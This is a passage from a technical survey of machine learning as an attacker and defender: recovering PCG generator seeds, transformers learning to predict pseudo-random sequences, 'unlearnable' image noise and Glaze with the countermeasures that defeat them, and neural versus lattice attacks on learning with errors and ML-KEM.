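This means testing $2^{37}$ guesses, or about 137 billion, at roughly 25 processor cycles each. A 32-core server finished in 42 seconds.

NumPy normally chooses the increment at random, which makes the attack harder because the attacker has to guess some low bits of the increment and five rotations, 51 bits in total, and needs 64 outputs, or 512 bytes. The attack is expected to take about 20,000 CPU hours. To test it, O'Neill sent the team a stream from a secret random seed. They recovered the seed at the first attempt using 12,500 CPU hours, or 35 minutes on a large cluster, and she confirmed it. A slower setting that almost never fails would take 200,000 CPU hours.

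PCG's secret is 255 bits long, nearly twice the length of a 128-bit AES key, yet a university team could recover it. This was possible because the underlying arithmetic is still linear, which lets an attacker guess a small part of the state and check it separately from the rest. *Attacks on Pseudo Random Number Generators Hiding a Linear Structure* (Martinez, 2021) uses lattices to break two more generators of this kind. One of them, the fast knapsack generator, had strong mathematical guarantees about its statistics, but for twelve years nobody had settled whether it could resist an attack.

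### Transformers on plain generators

All these attacks began with someone studying the generator's formula. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on LCG sequences without giving them the formula. In the smaller experiments, each number was a separate symbol, which gave the models no information about its digits or size. The test sequences used multipliers and increments absent from the training data, so the models had to infer the rule from the earlier numbers in each sequence.

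A transformer with one layer and one attention head (the component that selects which earlier positions to use) was enough to predict the next output when the modulus was fixed at 2,048. Two-layer transformers reached 100% accuracy at moduli up to $2^{32}$. The number of earlier outputs they needed grew roughly as $m^{1/4}$, where $m$ is the modulus, so it roughly doubled each time the modulus became 16 times larger.

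The team also worked out much of what the trained models compute. Consider the LCG with a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, which produces

$$1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, \dots$$

Numbers four steps apart have the same last two bits, and numbers eight steps apart differ by exactly 8. The models used this regularity by giving the most weight at each position to the number $2^k$ steps earlier, for the largest k that fitted within the sequence so far, and copying its lowest k bits. They predicted the higher bits from other positions at regular distances. Accuracy therefore jumped when the sequence length reached 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the models' internal representation of the numbers, the strongest direction separated odd from even, and the next two grouped numbers by their remainder after division by 4. The networks had thus learned to represent the numbers in binary, which suits this problem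 well.

When the modulus also varied and the test moduli did not appear in training, the models needed at least three layers, and the team tested only moduli up to $2^{16}$. One attention head tracked the largest number so far, which gives a rough estimate of the modulus. When the researchers replaced this head's output with its output on a sequence with modulus 1,024, the model often switched to predicting numbers below 1,024. Writing the inputs in base 256 helped with moduli that are powers of 2, and base 243 helped with powers of 3.

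Algebra is far better at this task. In a full-period LCG with modulus $2^{32}$, the differences between consecutive outputs are all odd, so division always works, and three consecutive outputs determine the multiplier, the increment and every later output. The Mersenne Twister may be even harder for a transformer to predict. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) analyses theoretically how transformers can express both generators. It also describes a model that simulates a 16-bit version of the Twister. But a network that can represent a function may still fail to learn it, as happens when transformers are trained on large parities.

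### Transformers on permuted generators

In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025), Tao and Barkeshli moved on to small PCGs, with states of 14 to 22 bits and outputs half as long. With 16-bit states, models trained on one type of generator became almost perfect after seeing 128 numbers of a new sequence. A single model trained on several types exceeded 90% accuracy after 512 numbers, without being given the type. When an LCG released only the top bit of each 16-bit state, the models still predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy.

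For the XSL-RR type, the number of outputs needed for 90% accuracy was almost exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{m}$, which is 128 for 16-bit states and 1,024 for 22-bit states. Tao and Barkeshli didn't establish why, but the short periods of the low bits probably explain it. After $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{m}$ steps, all but one of the bits in the lower half of the state have returned to their starting values, so the model can again compare the current point in the sequence with a very similar earlier one.

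These were the results for the largest states, each with a four-layer model on two A100 graphics processors:

| State | Position in sequence | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 bits | 512 | 99.07% | 4 hours |
| 20 bits | 640 | 96.97% | 10 hours |
| 22 bits | 1,279 | 92.57% | 12 hours |

At these sizes, accuracy depended heavily on the order of training. A model trained from scratch on 20-bit states was still at 4% accuracy after 75,000 steps. To get the 97% in the table, Tao and Barkeshli started from the finished 18-bit model and included 18-bit sequences as 1% of the training data, reducing that share to zero as training went on. They trained the 22-bit model the same way, starting from the 20-bit one.

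Part of the benefit came from how the models represented the output numbers. They grouped them by how many zeros their binary forms contain and how many separate runs the zeros make, counting a run that wraps around the end as one. For example, 00001111 and 00111100 belong to the same group. PCG disguises its output mainly by rotating the bits, which doesn't change either count, so the models had learned features that survive the rotation. The same groups appeared at every size, which helps explain why a model for small states was a good starting point for larger ones. However, this pattern describes only part of the representation, since the four strongest directions account for about 15% of its variation.

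### How far the networks are from full size

An attacker who knows the design of the small generators in Tao and Barkeshli's experiments can try every multiplier, increment and state, and about five outputs are enough to recognize the right combination. Tao and Barkeshli describe their task as beyond published classical attacks because those assume that the attacker knows the multiplier and the modulus, which is true of the attack on XSL-RR but not of this blind search. By their formulas, the search takes about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations for a 22-bit state, while the final stage of training the network took about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$, or about 90 times as many. The network takes less computation overall only if the attacker has many generators to predict, because once trained it needs about 80 billion operations for each new sequence.

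The transformer's main advantage is that the attacker doesn't have to understand the generator. Anyone who can run the software with different settings can produce the training data (about four million sequences at 22 bits). If no cryptanalyst has examined a new design, training a transformer on a small version of it could quickly reveal a weakness. The designer would learn much less if the transformer failed, because the results depended so much on the training order.

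The moduli in these experiments are far smaller than the 128-bit modulus of NumPy's generator. Each step in the table made the modulus four times larger and doubled the number of outputs required, and going from 22 bits to 128 would take 53 more such steps. If the square-root rule continued to hold, a model would need $2^{63}$ outputs before predicting reliably, whereas Bouillaguet's team needed 64. Generating $2^{63}$ outputs at a billion per second would take 292 years.

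## Images altered so that models cannot learn from them

Some people who want to keep photographs out of training data change the pixels slightly, so that all the pictures of birds, for example, share a faint pattern that no other class has. A network trained on these pictures learns to recognize the pattern instead of the birds, and then fails on ordinary photographs. Researchers call the altered pictures unlearnable examples and the pattern a shortcut. Designers of chips, obfuscators and random-number generators hope that their functions look too complicated to learn, whereas this defence adds something very simple. It works only while the pattern is simpler than the birds for the attacker's particular learner, so it depends directly on the attacker's inductive bias.

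### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, find the pattern by solving an optimization problem. The defender has images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and trains a surrogate network f, with weights θ, to stand in for the attacker's. The defender then looks for noise $\delta_i$ that solves

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

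The loss L measures how wrong the network is. The limit ε is 8/255, so no colour value moves by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. In practice, the defender trains the surrogate for a few steps, adjusts the noise to lower the loss further, and repeats both steps until the surrogate makes hardly any errors.

A network learns from its errors, so a low loss stops the learning. With ten classes, an untrained network gives the correct label a probability of about 0.1. Under the usual loss function, the training signal is proportional to the gap between this probability and 1, which starts at about 0.9. Once a shortcut has raised the probability to 0.99, the gap is 0.01 and the signal is 90 times weaker, leaving little to make the network learn about birds.

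Huang's team tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A ResNet-18 network classified 94.77% of clean test images correctly after training on the originals, but only 19.93% after training on the protected versions. Guessing would give 10%. The surrogate was also a ResNet-18, but the noise worked on other networks too. Accuracy fell from 91.27% to 29.00% for VGG-11 and from 95.04% to 20.25% for DenseNet-121. In these tests, each image had its own noise. Using one pattern for each class was slightly more effective, reducing ResNet-18's accuracy to 16.42%.

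### Why networks take the shortcut

An invisible change can be a strong signal because it adds up over many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values. If every bird picture receives the same random pattern of +8/255 and −8/255, on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1, a simple detector can multiply each value by the sign of the pattern at that position and add up the results. The pattern contributes 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, to the total. The picture's own colours contribute too, but mostly cancel because the signs are random. If colour values vary by about 0.25, the total typically varies by only √3,072 × 0.25, or about 14. The detector is therefore almost always right about whether a picture contains the pattern.

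This detector is a weighted sum, like the model of a single arbiter chain. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether weighted sums could also classify the noise that other methods produce. A linear model fitted error-minimizing noise with 100% accuracy and every other kind they tried with more than 90%, but it reached only 49.9% on the clean pictures. For a linear learner, then, the noise is much simpler than the pictures. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proves that some protected data sets, pictures and noise together, are linearly separable when the images are large enough or the noise is strong enough. A trainer can use this to detect the protection, since unprotected photographs are not that easy to classify.

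Yu and colleagues then skipped the optimization and generated random, linearly separable noise. It reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.54% and took less than three seconds to make, while error-minimizing noise took nearly an hour. They had to build the noise from square patches because independent noise in each pixel stopped working when the trainer shifted and flipped the images, as most trainers do. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) applies the same idea, using only linear classifiers to make the noise.

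The noise can work without being linearly separable, however. In autoregressive noise, each value follows from its neighbours by a fixed rule that differs between classes. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) reports that a linear model fits this noise with only 39.58% accuracy, compared with 53.88% on clean pictures, so a linear learner would find the pictures easier to learn than the noise. But a network with two convolutional layers separates the noise easily, because its small filters can test for each rule anywhere in the image.

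### Learners that miss the shortcut

Adversarial training is a slower way to train a network. At each step the trainer first changes every image, within some limit, in whatever way most increases the loss, and then teaches the network to classify the changed image correctly. There is a short argument for why this defeats small noise. If the protected image x′ differs from the original x by at most ε, then x is one of the images the trainer could have changed x′ into. The worst of those images can't have a lower loss than x does, so

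$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x'+\delta),\,y\big) \;\ge\; L\big(f(x),\,y\big)$$

A network that keeps the left side small must therefore also do well on the original images, which the trainer has never seen. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of this for whole distributions of data.

Sandoval-Segura's team compared adversarial training with a much cheaper method. They train a linear model on the protected images for a few passes, which gives one pattern of weights per class. They then subtract from every image whatever part of it lies along those ten patterns, and train an ordinary network on the rest. These are ResNet-18's accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 images, in per cent:

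| Noise in the training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Linear patterns removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.37 | 87.16 | 90.16 |
| Error-minimizing, per image | 24.56 | 85.64 | 65.17 |
| Error-minimizing, per class | 14.49 | 85.56 | 89.98 |
| Autoregressive | 13.77 | 84.09 | 13.03 |
| One pixel | 15.35 | 11.77 | 87.94 |
| One pixel plus error-minimizing | 20.11 | 12.22 | 39.43 |

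One-pixel noise gives the same pixel a conspicuous value in every image of a class. The change exceeds the limit ε, so the inequality doesn't apply and adversarial training fails, but fitting a linear model reveals the pixel at once. Autoregressive noise resists fitting a linear model but not adversarial training. A trainer who tries both methods and checks the results on a few hundred clean images reaches at least 84% in every row except the last. An attacker gains the same advantage by hedging over several description languages.

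Even simpler steps often defeat the protection. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) reports that converting the images to greyscale or compressing them as JPEGs restored average CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73% across 12 kinds of noise. Greyscale conversion mixes the three colours in fixed proportions. If a pattern raises red by 6 and lowers green by 3, the grey value changes by only about 0.03, which disappears in rounding. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including finely detailed patterns added to the image.

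A network with low accuracy can still have learned something about the pictures. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on protected images and retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean images. One network's accuracy rose from 7.96%, which is worse than guessing, to 69.99%. The same procedure on a network with random weights gave 35.97%. For per-class error-minimizing noise, the result was slightly worse than with random weights, so some kinds of noise do prevent the network from learning useful features.

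### Noise made for stronger learners

Defenders have answered by putting the stronger learner into the optimization problem. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, choose noise that keeps the loss low even after an adversarial trainer has changed the image by up to $\epsilon_a$:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_{\|\delta_i'\|_\infty \le \epsilon_a} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\delta_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

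They also average over random crops and flips. Without this averaging, the noise gave no protection against adversarial training. With ε at 8/255 and adversarial training that changed images by up to 4/255, ResNet-18 reached 48.16% accuracy when trained on the protected images, compared with 88.62% on images with ordinary error-minimizing noise and 89.51% on clean images. DenseNet-121 still reached 81.48% when trained on the protected images, close to its 83.27% on clean ones.

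The trainer can respond by raising the limit. Fu and colleagues point out, using the inequality above, that their noise can't suppress anything once the trainer's limit is as large as the defender's. Sandoval-Segura's team trained with a limit of 8/255 and got 87.07% accuracy, practically the same as on clean data. The defender can't keep strengthening the noise, because it would eventually become visible to people.

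Earlier noise fails when a trainer filters out fine detail, as compression does, so *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) spreads the noise over both coarse and fine patterns. Accuracy then stays close to random guessing even when the trainer removes all the coarse patterns. But a trainer can still wait for a better method, because the defender has to choose the noise before publishing the picture and can't change the copies afterwards.

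### What the certificates assume

A certificate that covered every learner would settle the matter, but it is doubtful that one could exist. The noise must be invisible, so people can still recognize the bird in a protected picture. Some rule therefore labels both protected and original pictures correctly, and at best the noise makes that rule harder to find.

The difficulty shows up in the definition used by Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*. They define the learnability of a protected data set as the highest accuracy on clean images that any network in some set Θ can reach:

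$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta} \Pr\big[f_\theta(x) = y\big]$$

If Θ included all possible weights, it would include those of a network trained on unprotected pictures. The resulting accuracy would be about 95% on CIFAR-10, whatever noise the defender added. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict Θ. The defender trains a surrogate on the protected images, and the certificate covers networks whose weights lie close to the surrogate's, with some random variation.

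The bound comes from a property of the normal distribution. Suppose the defender adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of the surrogate, many times over, and a fraction p of these copies score below 20%. If the starting weights then move by a distance of at most η, the fraction that score below 20% is still at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \eta/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 99.9% and η = σ, this comes to 98.2%. How the trainer arrived at the weights doesn't matter, which Wang and colleagues rightly present as an advantage. They also designed noise that lowers the certified accuracy by up to 18.9% on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, compared with earlier noise.

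But distance between weights is a poor measure of what a learner can do. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, leaves its function unchanged but can move its weights far from where they were. A trainer who starts from different random weights need not end up near the surrogate, and one who uses another architecture has weights that can't be compared with the surrogate's. Wang's team acknowledge that their certificate covers only some of the attackers a defender will meet.

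Small changes to the weights can also undo ordinary protection. In the experiment that motivated the certificate, Wang and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on images with error-minimizing noise and fine-tuned it on 5% to 10% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, keeping the weights close to their old values. Accuracy rose from around 10% to nearly 80%.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) is instead based on Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier can achieve on a given distribution. A high Bayes error on the protected data doesn't by itself limit accuracy on clean data, so the protection may still depend on the learner. For example, if someone gives 30% of the pictures random wrong labels, no classifier can predict the resulting labels with less than 30% error. A learner can still find the correct rule, because most pictures of each class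 have the right label.

### Protecting an artist's style

Artists face a related problem, because anyone can fine-tune an image generator on a small set of an artist's works and then produce new pictures in the same style. *Glaze* (2023) describes a tool of the same name that slightly changes an artwork so that the model's feature extractor, which turns an image into numbers, assigns it a different style. A generator trained on the altered works should then imitate the wrong style. The protection again depends on how a particular kind of learner represents images, although here there are no class labels for a shortcut to predict.

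Glaze was tested against mimics who knew its algorithm and feature extractor. Transforming the images before training didn't defeat it, and neither did training the generator beforehand to tolerate such changes. Against one improved countermeasure, artists still judged the imitations poor enough to rate the protection as successful in more than 85.3% of cases.

Outside tests found much weaker protection. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), human judges compared imitations based on protected works with imitations based on unprotected works by the same artist. If the protection had no effect, judges would prefer each kind half the time. They preferred the imitation based on protected works in 30% of cases when the mimic used ordinary fine-tuning and did not try to remove the protection. The Glaze evaluation had put the success rate at 10%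 or less, even for mimics who took countermeasures. The best single countermeasure, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to the artwork and then enlarges it with a model that removes the noise. It raised the median to 40%. When the mimic could pick the best result from four methods, the imitations for most artists were indistinguishable from those based on unprotected works.

The protection had some effect, since 40% is less than half. But countermeasures worked least well for artists whose style the generator couldn't imitate properly even from unprotected works. When every judge preferred the unprotected version, the visible traces of the protection were also gone, and neither imitation matched the artist's style well.

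*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025), a later study of similar tools, helps explain why basic processing is so effective. It examines protective noise against textual inversion, a method for teaching a generator a new subject from a few pictures. In tests on 50 images, heavy JPEG compression turned the carefully chosen noise into nearly random error.

### Determined and indifferent trainers

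A determined trainer knows or suspects that the images are protected and is willing to work around the protection. Such a trainer needs only one method that works, can test each one on a few clean images, and can keep the files until a better method appears. On the published evidence, noise doesn't reliably stop a determined trainer. The combination of one-pixel and error-minimizing noise held up best in the table above, but only against two methods.

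An indifferent trainer collects pictures in bulk and trains in the usual way. Such a trainer has little reason to use adversarial training, which in Sandoval-Segura's version needs roughly four times the computation and lowers accuracy on clean data from 94.37% to 87.16%. Without it, the protected pictures are mostly not useful. When Huang and colleagues protected 80% of CIFAR-10, a network trained on the whole dataset reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% for one trained only on the clean 20%. Without protection, the extra pictures would have raised accuracy to 94.95%.

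This outcome gives the trainer little reason to leave out the protected pictures, since they do no harm. Noise that lowers the model's accuracy is a stronger deterrent. In one test in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation*, accuracy was 91.16% after training on a clean half of the data and 69.68% when the protected half was added. A trainer who notices this will discard the protected pictures, which is what their owner wants. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) also presents noise that lowers accuracy when only part of the data carries it, and reports that the noise still works against trainers who use strong data augmentation without knowing about the protection.

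Whether altering one person's photographs protects that person depends on what the trainer is building. Huang's team altered the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a collection. A network trained to name the people in photographs correctly identified those 50 in only 16% of their pictures, compared with 86% for everyone else. But many face-recognition systems check whether two photographs show the same person, and the network still performed that task well on the 50 protected people. It had learned to compare faces from the other 10,525, and such a system can recognize people who aren't in its training data.

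Trainers may also defeat the noise without trying to. Many websites compress pictures as JPEG files when people upload them, which may remove some of the noise. Many trainers start from a network already trained on millions of clean photographs, and for such a network the content may be no more complex than the shortcut. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) examines this vulnerability to pretraining.

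## Learning with errors: a problem tested against several kinds of learner

Noise in the labels of a large parity function seems to protect the function from every known learner, whereas noise in a photograph protects it only from learners that find the noise easier to learn than the picture. The parity function's protection comes from the computation needed to find the secret, which cryptographers have studied for decades. It doesn't come from a long description, because the secret is short and the formula is public.

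### Parity with wrong labels

In parity with noise, a secret mask selects some of the input bits, but each label is wrong with probability η. Gaussian elimination works by adding examples together, and the label of a sum is right only if an even number of the added labels are wrong. For k examples, this happens with probability

$$\frac{1 + (1-2\eta)^k}{2}$$

With a 128-bit mask and η = 0.1, elimination typically adds together about 64 examples to isolate one bit of the mask, so the result is correct with probability 0.5000003.

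An attacker can instead solve for the mask using 128 examples, which works if all their labels are right. That happens about once in 720,000 attempts. A wrong mask is easy to recognize, since it fits only about half of the remaining examples. A PC can make that many attempts, so 128 bits are too few at this noise level. With 1,024 bits, the chance falls to about one in $7 \times 10^{46}$. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a faster method in 2000, but its running time still grows as $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ for an n-bit mask, and it needs a similarly large number of examples.

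### From bits to numbers

Learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, replaces the bits with numbers modulo q. The secret s is a list of n numbers. Each sample consists of a random list a and the number

$$b = \langle a, s\rangle + e \bmod q$$

where ⟨a,s⟩ is $a_1s_1 + \dots + a_ns_n$ and e is a small random error.

Take q = 17 and s = (3, 5). For a = (4, 7) the exact product is 47, or 13 modulo 17, and an error of +1 makes b = 14. For a = (2, 9) it is 51, or 0, and an error of −1 makes b = 16. An attacker who ignores the errors has to solve

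$$4s_1 + 7s_2 = 14, \qquad 2s_1 + 9s_2 = 16$$

Subtracting twice the second equation from the first gives $6s_2 = 16$ and increases the error to 3. Dividing by 6 means multiplying by 3, so the error becomes 9, more than half of 17. Elimination returns (13, 14), which is far from the secret.

The best-known system built on LWE is ML-KEM (formerly Kyber), a method for agreeing on encryption keys. The US standards agency NIST standardized it in 2024. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) lists its parameters. In the smallest version, q is 3,329 and the secret consists of 512 integers from −3 to 3, which fit in 1,536 bits.

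The public key contains 512 equations of the kind above. There are $7^{512}$, or about $2^{1437}$, possible secrets. If a wrong secret leaves random-looking errors, all 512 of them fall between −3 and 3 with probability $(7/3329)^{512}$, or about $2^{-4554}$. The public key therefore almost certainly determines the secret, and only the difficulty of the computation protects it. (ML-KEM groups its numbers into polynomials to save space, which adds some structure that plain LWE lacks.)

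### Attacks with lattices

The strongest known attacks treat LWE as a problem about lattices, the regular grids also used to break random-number generators. The possible secrets and their error-free products form a lattice, and the observed values of b give a point close to one of the lattice points. A primal attack searches for that lattice point, while a dual attack searches for combinations of samples in which the coordinates of a become small.

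In the example, subtracting the second sample from the first gives a = (2, −2) and b = −2. The exact product is −4, so the error has doubled to 2, but the product no longer wraps around the modulus. With hundreds of coordinates, it is hard to make them all small without letting the errors grow too large.

Both attacks rely mainly on an algorithm called BKZ, which improves a description of the lattice by working on blocks of β dimensions at a time. Larger dimensions and smaller moduli require larger blocks. With the fastest known methods, the work per block grows roughly as $2^{0.292\beta}$, so adding ten to β multiplies the work by about 7.5. Memory use also grows exponentially, and Wenger and colleagues report that one fast GPU implementation needs petabytes of memory above 160 dimensions.

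They also ran a standard estimator, using a slower method that needs less memory. For a 512-number secret with ML-KEM's modulus and only four nonzero entries, it estimated that a basic primal attack would take $2^{260}$ steps. With a 28-bit modulus and 12 nonzero entries, the estimate fell to $2^{63}$, because the errors are tiny compared with that modulus. These estimates are rough. For another attack, the estimator predicted 0.9 hours for a run that took 65 hours.

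### Why networks find modular sums hard

Without the modulus, an attacker could find s by linear regression, which tolerates noise well. *SALSA* (Wenger, Chen and colleagues, 2022) therefore first tested whether transformers could learn modular arithmetic at all. With one secret number and no errors, a model needed between 10q and 50q examples to learn multiplication by s modulo q, although an attacker can find s by division from a single example when q is prime. With two secret numbers, accuracy exceeded 90% at q = 967 but was only 30% at q = 1,471. Every model failed with more than two secret numbers of unrestricted size.

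As with parity, the reason is that a partly correct guess at the secret scores no better than a completely wrong one. If the secret has 1s in positions 2, 5 and 9 and 0s elsewhere, knowing $a_2$ and $a_5$ doesn't help to predict b, because $a_9$ is equally likely to shift b to any value modulo q.

The way numbers are encoded also affects how well the network learns. SALSA wrote them as digits, and its models learned multiplication for moduli of up to 18 bits in base 5, 21 bits in base 7 and 22 bits in base 128. The team could not explain the differences. Digits also don't show that 16 and 0 are neighbours modulo 17.

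Stevens, Wenger and colleagues (2024), in *SALSA FRESCA*, placed the numbers on a circle instead, so that a becomes the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{q},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{q}\right)$$

Neighbours modulo q are now close together, and adding a number corresponds to a rotation. For q = 2 the two points are +1 and −1, which is the encoding that turns parity into a product.

This encoding can trap a network during training. A network that can't yet predict b minimizes its average squared error by answering with the centre of the circle, where it learns very little. In *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) add a penalty of $0.1(r^2 + 1/r^2)$, where r is the answer's distance from the centre. The penalty is smallest at r = 1, on the circle.

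Training on easier examples helps too. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) reports on a standard transformer trained to add 16 numbers modulo 257, with no errors in the data. Its answers were off by at most 0.5% of the modulus in only 1.3% of tests. Changing the loss function and the mix of training examples raised this to 99.8%. The new mix included examples in which more of the numbers were zero. An LWE attacker can't request such examples and has to use lattice reduction to get anything similar.

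### Reading the secret from a half-trained model

SALSA can work with an inaccurate network. It trains a transformer to predict b from a, and starts looking for the secret once 30% of the predictions are off by no more than a tenth of the modulus, compared with 20% for random guesses.

To test whether $s_i$ is 0, the attacker changes only $a_i$ and runs the model again. If $s_i$ is 0, the prediction should hardly change. If the secret contains only 0s and 1s and the attacker adds q/2 to $a_i$, the prediction should change by about q/2 when $s_i$ is 1. Averaging over many inputs compensates for the model's mistakes. Even if the attacker has seen only random samples from the real system, they can make unlimited membership queries to the model.

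A candidate secret is easy to check. With q = 251 and errors that have a standard deviation of 3, the differences between b and ⟨a,s⟩ have a standard deviation of about 3 if the secret is correct and about 72.5 if it is wrong.

This procedure can recover s using any model that predicts b well enough on random inputs, not only a transformer. So if recovering s is infeasible, predicting b this well is infeasible for every kind of learner.

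### What lattice reduction adds

The original SALSA handled up to 128 dimensions, but only with three 1s in the secret. There are 341,376 ways to place three 1s in 128 positions, so exhaustive search would have been enough to find the secret. SALSA also needed millions of samples made with the same secret.

Its successor, PICANTE, solved the second problem by collecting only 4n samples. It repeatedly runs BKZ on random subsets of these samples and keeps the resulting combinations, which gives about four million training examples with smaller coordinates and larger errors. *SALSA VERDE* (Li, Wenger and colleagues, 2023) improved this preprocessing and extended the attack to secrets that also contain −1. FRESCA reached 1,024 dimensions by using the circular encoding and making preprocessing 25 times faster.

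The table gives the largest number of 1s recovered in secrets made only of 0s and 1s, as Alfarano and colleagues report them:

| Attack | Dimension | Bits in modulus | 1s in the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICANTE (2023) | 256 | 23 | 31 |
| PICANTE (2023) | 350 | 32 | 60 |
| VERDE (2023) | 256 | 12 | 8 |
| VERDE (2023) | 512 | 41 | 63 |
| Alfarano and colleagues (2026) | 256 | 12 | 14 |
| Alfarano and colleagues (2026) | 256 | 20 | 70 |
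| Alfarano and colleagues (2026) | 512 | 28 | 12 |
| Alfarano and colleagues (2026) | 512 | 41 | 75 |

A large modulus helps the attacker because BKZ can reduce more coordinates. In 256 dimensions, BKZ leaves 34 coordinates unreduced with a 20-bit modulus and 143 with a 12-bit one. Researchers call the secret's entries at the unreduced positions "cruel" and the others "cool". Until 2024, networks recovered only secrets with at most three nonzero cruel entries. Wenger and colleagues attributed this limit to how often a sum of several unreduced numbers wraps around the modulus.

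Alfarano's team raised the limit to eight, mainly by using more data and repeating examples during training. In a test with unreduced, error-free samples in 64 dimensions, networks never found a secret with six 1s when trained once on each of 50 million examples, but succeeded when trained ten times on each of 20 million. Adding parameters didn't help.

Once the attacker has the cruel entries, finding the cool ones is a regression problem. The team replaced ordinary linear regression with a stepwise method that fixes one entry at a time. Such methods ignore correlations between the inputs, which is why statisticians usually discourage them, but this inductive bias suits the data here because the inputs are almost uncorrelated. In one test, given the cruel entries of 20 secrets with 60 ones each, linear regression recovered none of the secrets and the stepwise method recovered 14.

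Two of the records need qualification. With the 12-bit modulus, about eight of a secret's 14 ones would normally be cruel, but the recovered secret had only five, so it was easier to recover than average. The record of 75 came from synthetic samples that imitate the output of BKZ, and making those requires knowing the secret. The highest with real reduced samples was 70. The synthetic and real data gave similar results wherever the team compared them, so an attacker could probably reach 75 by reducing 20 million real samples, which would take about half a million CPU hours at the rate the team reports.

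### Comparison with tuned lattice attacks

The benchmark by Wenger and colleagues compared SALSA with three other attacks on secrets with few nonzero entries. With ML-KEM's modulus and 512 secret numbers, SALSA recovered a secret with nine nonzero entries in one of ten attempts, taking 36 hours on over 3,000 CPUs and 256 graphics processors. Cool & Cruel, which uses the same reduced samples but tries the cruel entries by brute force, recovered a secret with 11 nonzero entries. The basic primal attack recovered no secret in over 1,100 hours.

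*Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE* (Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues, 2026) objects that the benchmark used the primal attack badly. When most of the secret is zero, an attacker should guess a set of positions that are all zero, delete them and solve the smaller problem. In 128 dimensions with eight nonzero entries, a guess of 38 positions is right about once in 18 attempts. With a 10-bit modulus, this attack solved all ten test problems, averaging 25 seconds each, while Cool & Cruel solved none.

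A related version, which also tries a few nonzero values at the deleted positions, solved five of six benchmark problems whose secrets have 11 nonzero entries. It took at most six hours on one server with one graphics processor. Cool & Cruel had solved two of ten in about 28 hours, using 161 CPU cores and 256 graphics processors. The new attack also recovered secrets with 12 nonzero entries.

Karenin and colleagues also prove that Cool & Cruel is a version of a dual attack published in 2017. They argue that SALSA appears to be a dual attack too, with the network serving as a statistical test. On this account, lattice reduction makes the larger problems solvable, and the network is one way of using its output. Alfarano and colleagues compare their stronger results only with Cool & Cruel and earlier neural attacks, so it isn't clear whether they would beat a well-tuned primal attack.

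### The distance to ML-KEM

The secrets in these experiments are far sparser than real ones. In the smallest version of ML-KEM, each entry of the secret is nonzero with probability 11/16, so a secret has 352 nonzero entries on average, compared with 9 for SALSA and 12 for the improved primal attack. The probability that a real secret has 11 or fewer nonzero entries is about $2^{-773}$. The neural attacks that recovered secrets with dozens of nonzero entries all used much larger moduli, which make the problem easier.

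Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, has a smaller security margin. Its designers often choose sparse secrets for speed, and in some schemes only 64 of the secret's 16,384 entries are nonzero. Karenin and colleagues cite proposals with 22 or 24 nonzero entries in large dimensions. They conclude that the benchmark attacks don't threaten existing systems but come close to the parameter range that efficient homomorphic encryption uses.

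Part of the gap reflects the networks' bias. The limit of three cruel entries looked firm until a different training schedule raised it to eight, so a defender would have been wrong to treat three as a property of LWE. Other networks may raise the limit further.

ML-KEM's designers chose its parameters to withstand the best known lattice attacks, so the case for its security never depended on neural networks failing. On the benchmark's sparse secrets, tuned lattice attacks already do better than SALSA. A network could improve a great deal without changing the security estimate, as long as it didn't overtake those attacks. Nobody has proved that a network can't overtake them, and if one did, the estimate would have to fall, because the hardness claim covers networks too.

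### A chip that decrypts

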